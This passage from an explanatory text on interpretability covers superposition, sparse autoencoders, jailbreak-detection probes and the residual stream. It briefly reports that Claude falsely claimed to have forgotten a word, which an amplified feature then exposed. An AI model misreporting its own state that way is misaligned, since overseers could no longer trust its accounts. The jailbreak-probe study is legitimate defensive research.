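3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The more closely they correlate, the higher the score.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

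Even a high score can be misleading, because simulation scoring tends to favour explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it is not.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations by checking whether each neuron was active on all the text its explanation covered and on no other text. They also replaced the neuron's activation with its value from another input to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. This is a more serious problem than low scores, because an explanation may predict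 when a neuron is active without describing what the model uses it for.

Much of the work on automated description has since moved from neurons to the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used these directions in place of neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Describing them is a larger task. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that one public collection of them, for two fairly small models, would need tens of millions of explanations.

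Producing explanations on this scale is now feasible, but checking them is still difficult. Cardoso and colleagues wrote the explanations for their 2026 tests themselves because some patterns were hard to infer from examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations with paid raters, budgeted about $2.20 for each neuron-explanation pair. With three raters per input and 180 inputs per neuron, the expected error in the scores was still 20% to 25%. At that price, checking one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 would cost about $680,000.

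## Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Elhage and colleagues redesigned the neurons of a language model because they suspected that most were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. Researchers already knew of this problem from InceptionV1. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest description of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to 2016, and neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon "mixed selectivity".

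### Cats, cars and dogs

InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle visual property shared by all three. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron had several separate meanings.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. A researcher can interpret the weight between a wheel neuron and a car neuron because each neuron has one meaning. If each had five, the same weight would stand for 25 possible connections, which the researcher could not examine separately. Adding a third such neuron to the chain would create 125 possible paths.

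The other observation concerns the car neuron that combines windows and wheels. This neuron responds only to cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues argued that difficulty telling cars from dogs could not explain this mixing, since the network had already separated them. They suggested that sharing neurons leaves more of them free for other tasks, and they called the phenomenon superposition.

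A later layer can still recover the car feature from the combined activity of several neurons. Suppose each feature activates two of four neurons. There are six possible pairs, so the four neurons can represent six features, although each neuron responds to three of them. This works as long as only one feature is present at a time. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, just as they would be if the features for neurons 1 and 3 and neurons 2 and 4 occurred together.

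### Nearly perpendicular directions

The superposition hypothesis generalizes this idea from pairs of neurons to directions. If two features have perpendicular directions, measuring the activation along one direction picks up nothing from the other feature. A layer with n neurons can have only n perpendicular directions. But if the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

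Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. If two directions are 85 degrees apart, a feature with an activation of 1 along one also shows up as about 0.09 along the other. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them can then interfere at once. A non-linear function such as ReLU can also filter out small errors.

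Language researchers had a version of this idea before the Circuits thread. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a sum of separate vectors for its meanings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) credit this as the earliest version they know of.

### A network whose features are known

Nobody has a list of InceptionV1's true features, so it is hard to check whether the network represents more of them than it has neurons. *Toy Models* gets around this with tiny networks and artificial data. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which counts as one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

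x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights whose columns are the directions of the features. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, which reads the features back, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimizes the squared error

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a classifier with many dog breeds, for example, floppy ears would be more important than most features.

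Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. Representing another feature reduces the error, but each overlap between two directions adds a penalty, and beyond m features the penalty always outweighs the gain. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is active. They push the other outputs below zero, and the ReLU sets those outputs to zero, which is the correct value.

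*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the smallest case, in which a network has a single number to store two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active with probability p. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, its average squared error is p. It can instead store the difference x₁ − x₂, so that positive values mean the first feature and negative values the second. This fails only when both are active, because the difference is then zero and the network misses both, so the average error is 2p². Storing the difference therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 when the network stores only one feature.

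In this comparison, the better arrangement changes abruptly at a threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They varied the sparsity of both features and the relative importance of one, training ten networks for each combination. The networks did not represent that feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, depending on the combination, and the borders between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved the two-feature case exactly, found that part of the transition is smooth. He also found another arrangement, in which both features point the same way and the network does not distinguish them.

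### The pentagon

In the best-known example, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. Features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are

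(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zero. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false positives but reduce the correct output to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

With these settings, the correction also reduces a feature's true value of 0.5 to 0.28, and the trained networks end up with only a slight negative bias. The correction fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their outputs are 0, while feature 2, which is absent, comes out as 0.45. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active in only about 2% of inputs, so the network gains more from representing all five than it loses from such mistakes.

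In larger toy networks, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. This geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who thought it was probably at least partly peculiar to their model. They were more confident in superposition itself, which several outside researchers reproduced in the same kind of network.

### Computing with shared neurons

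The toy model leaves an important gap in explaining polysemantic neurons because its middle layer has no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves every output unchanged, so a feature has no reason to line up with one axis rather than another. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, where attention heads and MLP layers share a limited number of dimensions. InceptionV1's layers and MLP layers, however, have a privileged basis. Their non-linear functions make the neurons special axes, which gives features some reason to align with them.

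Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer and gave the network something to calculate, the absolute value of each feature. One feature normally needs two neurons for this, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with 100 features and only 40 neurons. When the features were always active, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active one time in ten, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at one time in a thousand, all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels, the networks had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does.

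Some of the networks shared a neuron unequally between two features. For example, feature A might enter a neuron with a weight of 2 and leave with a weight of ½, while feature B enters with −½ and leaves with 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but an incorrect 4 to B's. In that case, a second neuron inhibits B's output strongly enough to make it negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

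Many neurons in these networks had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features. If language models have the same pattern, that would explain why the examples that most strongly activated an MLP neuron had been such a poor guide to what that neuron responded to.

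The absolute value is a very simple calculation, though, and computing new features probably needs more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of true-or-false features. The number of these features that can be stored grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number a network can compute grows at most roughly as the square of its number of neurons, which still allows far more features than neurons.

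### Is there more superposition in transformers?

*Toy Models* says that many neurons in InceptionV1's early layers clearly correspond to features, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Its theory is that sparser features favour superposition, which could explain the difference. Edges are common in photographs, whereas a language model may have learned about a person who is mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

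Elhage and colleagues point to two observations that fit this account. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and features in later layers, such as floppy ears, are rarer than edges. In transformers, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer has to distinguish the meanings of a token like "die" in different languages, it needs a great many features, each very rare.

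Both observations come from the group's experience, without counts that would allow a comparison between the two architectures. The group's earlier blind ratings of neurons covered only transformers. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measures polysemanticity in GPT-2 by taking the 30% of neurons most active for each class of text and checking how many the classes share. For the two classes of the IMDB dataset, positive and negative film reviews, the overlap was over 60%. But two random selections of 30% would overlap by 30% on average, and the method would count a neuron that responds to film reviews in general as polysemantic.

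Language further complicates the comparison because many words have several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will be active whether the word refers to a river or to money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemanticity overlooked this, so a neuron tied to one word form could appear to combine unrelated concepts. Some of the apparent difference between language and vision may therefore come from how researchers count polysemantic neurons. The claim that transformers have far more superposition than vision networks is plausible and matches the experience of people who have studied both, but nobody in this literature has tested it with the same measure on both.

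### Other explanations

Even a fair count of polysemantic neurons would not show how much superposition there is. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. If the features' directions rotate by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. A privileged basis makes such a rotation less likely but does not rule it out.

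Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, as summarized in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, showed that random starting weights can place a neuron close to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons for all of them. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. The car circuit does not rule out this explanation, because it shows that the network could distinguish cars from dogs in one layer, but training might have mixed them in the next by chance.

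If networks mix features to save space, making each neuron represent a single feature will usually reduce performance, but if the mixing is accidental, a better training procedure might remove it without that loss. In a comment on *Toy Models*, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported a training and initialization method that made their toy networks free of polysemantic neurons, in some cases apparently without reducing performance. It's quite possible that both mechanisms operate in the same network.

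More radically, features may not be straight directions at all. The *Polytope Lens* paper proposes describing networks in terms of polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of activation space. *Toy Models* also gives an example of how a network could pack two numbers into one without using directions. If x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the network could keep only the first decimal of x and put the digits of y after it, giving 0.352. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover y and the approximate value of x. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this widely, partly because it requires very steep functions.

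A transformer trained on Othello moves provided a test of whether features are directions. A non-linear probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) could recover the state of the board, but linear probes could not. This seemed to be evidence against the idea. Olah suggested that the linear probes might have been trained to detect the wrong features. Neel Nanda then found that the network represents each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and linear probes could recover the board in those terms. The result confirmed a prediction that could well have been wrong, although in only one small network.

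### Reading the features back

Recent theoretical work examines how easily a later layer, or a researcher, can recover the features from their overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition that requires both overlap and a single procedure that recovers every feature to a chosen accuracy. How well the features can be recovered depends heavily on the procedure. In the example with two features in one number, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but no linear method can explain more than half of either feature's variance. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that is present and the network could use.

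In theory, for large layers in which k features can be active at once, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with k² to recover every combination. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation can do this with a number roughly proportional to k. This gives some reason to hope that researchers can separate the features after training, for example with sparse autoencoders. However, these guarantees assume that the feature directions are known, and researchers have to estimate them in a trained network.

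Even if we knew the features' directions, the weights could still mislead us. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a weight of 0.31 between unrelated neighbouring features because their directions overlap. Someone reading the circuit could mistake this weight for a real connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding its circuits in general.

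## Sparse autoencoders as a way to separate features

If a layer stores its features in superposition, researchers can either train a different network that keeps the features apart or take an ordinary network and find the features' directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues tried the first approach with their redesigned neurons. Bricken and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, had abandoned it by October 2023. They had trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

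"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a small calculation to explain why training can favour a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together and each predict a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to find the feature directions in a network that had already been trained.

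### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called a dictionary. First, an encoder calculates how active each direction is:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c).

A decoder then adds up the directions in these proportions:

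x′ = W_d f + b.

The columns of W_d are the directions, usually with a length of 1, f lists their activations, and b and c are biases. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimize

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero.

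For example, take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions, d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and d₃ = (−1, 0). The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. If x = (2, 1), the encoder calculates

- 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for d₁,
- 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 for d₂,
- −1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = −2 for d₃, which ReLU turns into zero.

The decoder then rebuilds 2d₁ + 1d₂ = (2, 1) exactly. Because there are more directions than neurons, other sums give the same result. One is 2.6d₁ + 1.8d₂ + 1d₃, but its activations add up to 5.4 instead of 3, so the penalty is lower for the sum with two active directions.

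The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Lowering one of the two activations by δ adds δ² to the error but reduces the penalty by λδ, so the loss is lowest when each is too small by λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activations would be 1.9 and 0.9 instead of 2 and 1. Several SAE variants are meant to avoid problems of this kind. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, adds a gate to the encoder, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs set every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

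Bricken and colleagues tried some methods more powerful than SAEs for finding sparse sums, but worried that these might recover features the network could not access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the network is.

### Where the method came from

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they hardly knew how to find the right directions in a vision network. The method researchers eventually used, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), came mostly from elsewhere. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) traces it to Olshausen and Field, who in the 1990s described each natural image as a sum of a few elements. Those elements modeled neurons in the brain, whereas in an SAE the neurons' activations are the data and the elements are the features that combine to produce them. SAEs also began with images, and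 early ones learned features such as edges directly from pictures, according to *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts.

Language researchers had meanwhile applied dictionary learning, the general name for such methods, to word embeddings. Arora and colleagues used it in 2018 to separate the senses of ambiguous words. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a transformer, across all layers at once. Gabriel Goh, who took part in the Circuits thread, had tried something similar on embeddings in 2016. The idea started in the study of vision but reached language models before the circuits researchers adopted it.

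### First results on small models

Two papers brought SAEs wide attention in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), working outside Anthropic, studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They measured interpretability with the automated GPT-4 scoring that OpenAI had introduced for neurons, and applied it to 150 features from each of the SAE, the original axes, random directions and two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis.

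The SAE features did much better in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Even in layer 1, the first five features in the dictionary, which were not chosen for quality, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be harder to explain from the text that activates them because their role has more to do with their effect on the output.

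"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (Cunningham et al., 2023) includes causal evidence. One experiment used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to name the right person, and replaced feature activations with those from a sentence with a different name. Shifting the model's predictions by the same amount required replacing fewer SAE features than principal components.

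Bricken and colleagues used an even simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on the SAE with 4,096. A member of the team scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid the weakness of the group's earlier ratings, he looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The team considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not suggest what the neuron represented.

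One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a study of single neurons would have missed the feature. When the team fixed the feature at its maximum value, the model generated Arabic script. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. They could interpret few of its features other than those for single tokens, which suggests that the original features did not come from the text alone.

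Other features were unexpected. The dictionary had three features for base64, which encodes computer data as letters and digits. One was active mainly on letters and another on digits. The third was puzzling until the team decoded the examples that activated it and found that they contained ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues compare this to the discovery of high-low frequency detectors in vision networks.

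### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether this would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

They used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check whether features activated on text that matched their descriptions. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that fitted the description cleanly. The strongest activations all fitted well, but the weaker ones fitted less well. The team had chosen features with simple meanings, so these ratings give little evidence about other features. They also used automated explanations to compare 100 random features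 with 100 random neurons, and found the features significantly more interpretable on average.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and in several other languages. To steer a model, a researcher chooses a value v for feature i and adds

(v − fᵢ)dᵢ

to the activations before the model continues. With the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A less famous feature responds to errors in program code. It was active on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code, while lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. This is better evidence than the bridge, since the feature affected how the model handled the code and did more than bring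 up a topic.

The team had trained the dictionaries only on text, but the features also responded when the model was given images. Pictures of the bridge, for example, activated the bridge feature. Image activations are very different from the SAE's training data, so this response is hard to explain as something the SAE merely picked up from text. More likely, the model uses much the same direction for the bridge in words and in pictures, a little like the CLIP neurons that respond to both a person's face and their written name. Templeton and colleagues describe the observation as very preliminary.

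This work kept the idea from InceptionV1 research that features are directions, along with many of the ways of testing them. Bricken and colleagues borrowed a plot from the curve-detector study that shows how much of a feature's total activation comes from examples that fit its description. But the neuron was no longer the natural unit of study. Of a random sample of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Researchers could inspect a curve detector in InceptionV1 directly, but to find features in a language model this way, they first have to train a second network, and all later findings depend on how well that network works.

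### Missing, split and absorbed features

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that the remaining few per cent may depend on a great many rare features.

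Templeton and colleagues found signs that their dictionaries missed many of the model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even their largest dictionary, of 34 million features, covered only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how common it was in the text. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They think finding all the features this way would take far more computing power than training the model.

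Larger dictionaries also change the features that smaller ones found. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. They consider it fairly harmless because a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a larger one, which is reasonable for someone exploring a model. But the number of features and how finely they divide a subject depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, so an SAE does not provide a definitive list of the model's concepts.

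Absorption is a more serious problem because it can make a feature's description wrong. Suppose that every input with the feature "poodle" also has the feature "dog", that their directions are perpendicular and that each has an activation of 1. If the SAE uses a separate direction for each, the penalty for a poodle is 2λ. It can instead learn a direction halfway between the two, which reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of about 1.41 and lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "dog" feature then stays off for poodles, though its strongest examples still show dogs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for features nested this way, more absorption lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

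### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers had no list of true features to check SAEs against, so they had mostly judged them by reconstruction error, sparsity and how interpretable the features looked. In 2025, several researchers tested whether SAEs were useful for other tasks. The obvious alternative was the linear probe, which needs labelled examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature did much worse. About 20 features together could fit the training examples,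 but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the new jailbreaks when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The reconstructions had apparently lost information that mattered for this task, so the small number of features was not the only cause of the gap.

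In April 2024, scaling up SAEs was one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. After these and similar results, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes more broadly, on 113 classification tasks. The test simulated a researcher who uses validation data to choose the best of several probes, then applies it to new data. If SAEs offer anything extra, adding SAE probes to five standard methods should improve that researcher's results. Under normal conditions, the researcher would have chosen the SAE probe on 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also made no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced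 classes or wrong labels, where the team had expected interpretable features to help most. When the test data differed from the training data, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

The two studies overlap, since they share two authors and both rely mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Even so, the range of tasks makes it hard to attribute the results to one unlucky choice. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which has the same lead authors as the broader study, adds that reconstruction error, the measure researchers had been using to improve SAEs, may be a poor guide to their usefulness.

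Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that a probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. One of the active features was for internal conflict, which they say they might not have thought to look for. When they strengthened this feature, Claude revealed the word and said that it could not forget. They also built simple probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected.

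This is a fair point, and the tests with labelled data mostly don't address it. But discovery is much harder to measure than classification, so this defence relies heavily on individual examples. There is also some evidence against it. Robert Aizi reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in the Othello transformer, where researchers know which features to expect. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to match the SAEs' apparent success at spotting faulty datasets. Smith and colleagues still found SAEs useful for this, and think that a variant called the Matryoshka SAE has made substantial progress on absorption.

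### Features that are not straight lines

A different criticism concerns the idea, taken from vision research, that features are directions. An SAE can only add up straight directions, but a network may represent something like temperature along a curve. The interpretability company Goodfire examined this in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, first with artificial data shaped like spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Depending on how many directions the SAE used, it sometimes gave each point on a shape its own feature ("shattering") and sometimes described the whole shape with a few shared features. In real networks, Goodfire found a mixture of the two, which it calls "dilution".

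For temperature, one feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows that the features are parts of the same curve. Such curves may also explain some feature splitting, since a larger dictionary can divide a curve into smaller pieces without representing any new concepts.

Goodfire nevertheless considers SAEs useful. It recovered several curved structures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B by grouping features according to when they are active together. Other researchers still use them too. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs as a scalable way to break activations down into interpretable features, and Cardoso and colleagues used SAE directions to test their text-generation method the same year. But the hope that an SAE would reveal a model's true set of concepts has weakened. Smith and colleagues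 doubt that such a set exists, and Goodfire is developing new architectures that look for curved structures directly.

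## The residual stream

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, and the vision network InceptionV1 has nothing like it. In the vision work, researchers had started from single neurons and read weights only between neighbouring layers. They had to give up both habits because of the residual stream.

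### A running sum

In a simple convolutional network, each layer replaces the activations of the layer before:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁h₀), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁), and so on.

If layer 10 needs something that layer 2 computed, every layer in between has to pass it on through its own weights and its own non-linear function. A transformer layer adds to the existing activations instead. If x₀ is a token's embedding and Fᵢ is the output of the i-th attention or MLP layer at that position, the stream after n layers is

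xₙ = x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ.

A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a table of weights, W_I. It "writes" by multiplying its result by another table, W_O, and adding the product to the stream. Each layer also rescales the stream before reading it. Elhage and colleagues mostly ignore this step in the *Mathematical Framework* because, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input, it can be merged into the weights.

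Vision researchers already knew running sums from ResNets, a family of image classifiers that came after InceptionV1. But a ResNet applies a non-linear function to the sum itself, or whenever a layer reads from it. In a transformer, all the non-linear steps except the rescaling happen inside the layers. In his 2023 talk, Olah named the residual stream and attention heads as the two deep architectural differences between transformers and vision networks, and added that even ResNets are not quite the same.

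### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

This small difference from ResNets is why the stream has no privileged basis. Suppose someone rotates the stream with a matrix R, whose reverse rotation is Rᵀ. They replace the embedding x₀ with Rx₀ and every writing table W_O with RW_O, so that the stream is Rx wherever it used to be x. They also replace every reading table W_I with W_I Rᵀ. Each layer then receives

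(W_I Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_I x,

which is exactly what it received before, so the model gives the same output for every text.

For example, suppose the stream is (2, 1) and a neuron reads it with weights (3, 1), which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the stream to (−1, 2) and the weights to (−1, 3), and the result is still (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7. The stream's first coordinate changes from 2 to −1 without affecting the model.

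The same trick fails where ReLU acts on each number separately. ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 2). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order changes the result, neurons do have a privileged basis.

The residual stream has no preferred axes, so the architecture gives no reason to study the stream's coordinates one at a time, the way vision researchers studied neurons. Cunningham and colleagues gave this as a reason for learning feature directions from the activations.

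### Coordinates that stand out anyway

The rotation argument concerns only what a transformer can compute. Training can still favour some axes over others, and Tim Dettmers found that it does in large transformers, where a few coordinates of the stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be very unlikely if features pointed in random directions, because in a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature would typically contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length to any one coordinate.

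In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model of that width. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates. To avoid relying on a threshold, the researchers also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations, as the theory predicts for a stream without special axes.

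They then tested the possible causes one at a time. Layer normalization, the rescaling step, treats coordinates individually to a small extent, but the outliers remained in a model trained with a version that does not. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic might also favour some axes, but rotating a finished model hardly changed its performance, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well.

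These last models also gave the best clue to the cause of the outliers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared there too. The researchers suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored, but they had not proved it. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a model with 12 million parameters had no privileged basis when trained with SGD, a simpler algorithm. This supports the explanation, although the model was very small.

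The outliers therefore seem to be a by-product of training, and the rotation argument is still right about the architecture. But removing an outlier can badly damage a model, so researchers can't ignore them. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found another pattern, that individual coordinates change quite continuously from layer to layer, but this may show only that each layer adds a little to what is already there. None of this evidence makes a typical coordinate a good candidate for a feature.

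### Virtual weights

Researchers can avoid the choice of axes altogether by studying how layers affect each other through the stream. Suppose the neurons in an early layer have activations a. The layer adds W_O a to the stream, and this term is still part of the sum when a later layer reads it. The early layer's direct contribution to the later layer's input is therefore

W_I(W_O a) = (W_I W_O)a.

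Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O the "virtual weights" between the two layers. For example, if an early neuron writes along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a much later neuron reads with the weights (1, 0.5, 2), the virtual weight between them is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1. A third neuron that reads with (0.8, −0.6, 5) has a virtual weight of 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0, so it receives nothing directly from the first. Rotating the stream leaves these virtual weights unchanged, because the R in one table cancels the Rᵀ in the other.

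Virtual weights extend the reading of weights, which had worked on InceptionV1's car detector, to layers that are far apart. The grids for the curve detectors left out a ReLU, but the direct path through the residual stream has none. The drawback is the number of connections. A transformer with 50 MLP layers has 1,225 pairs of MLP layers, and attention heads add more because they connect through the stream in the same way. Many virtual weights may also reflect only the overlap between features in superposition.

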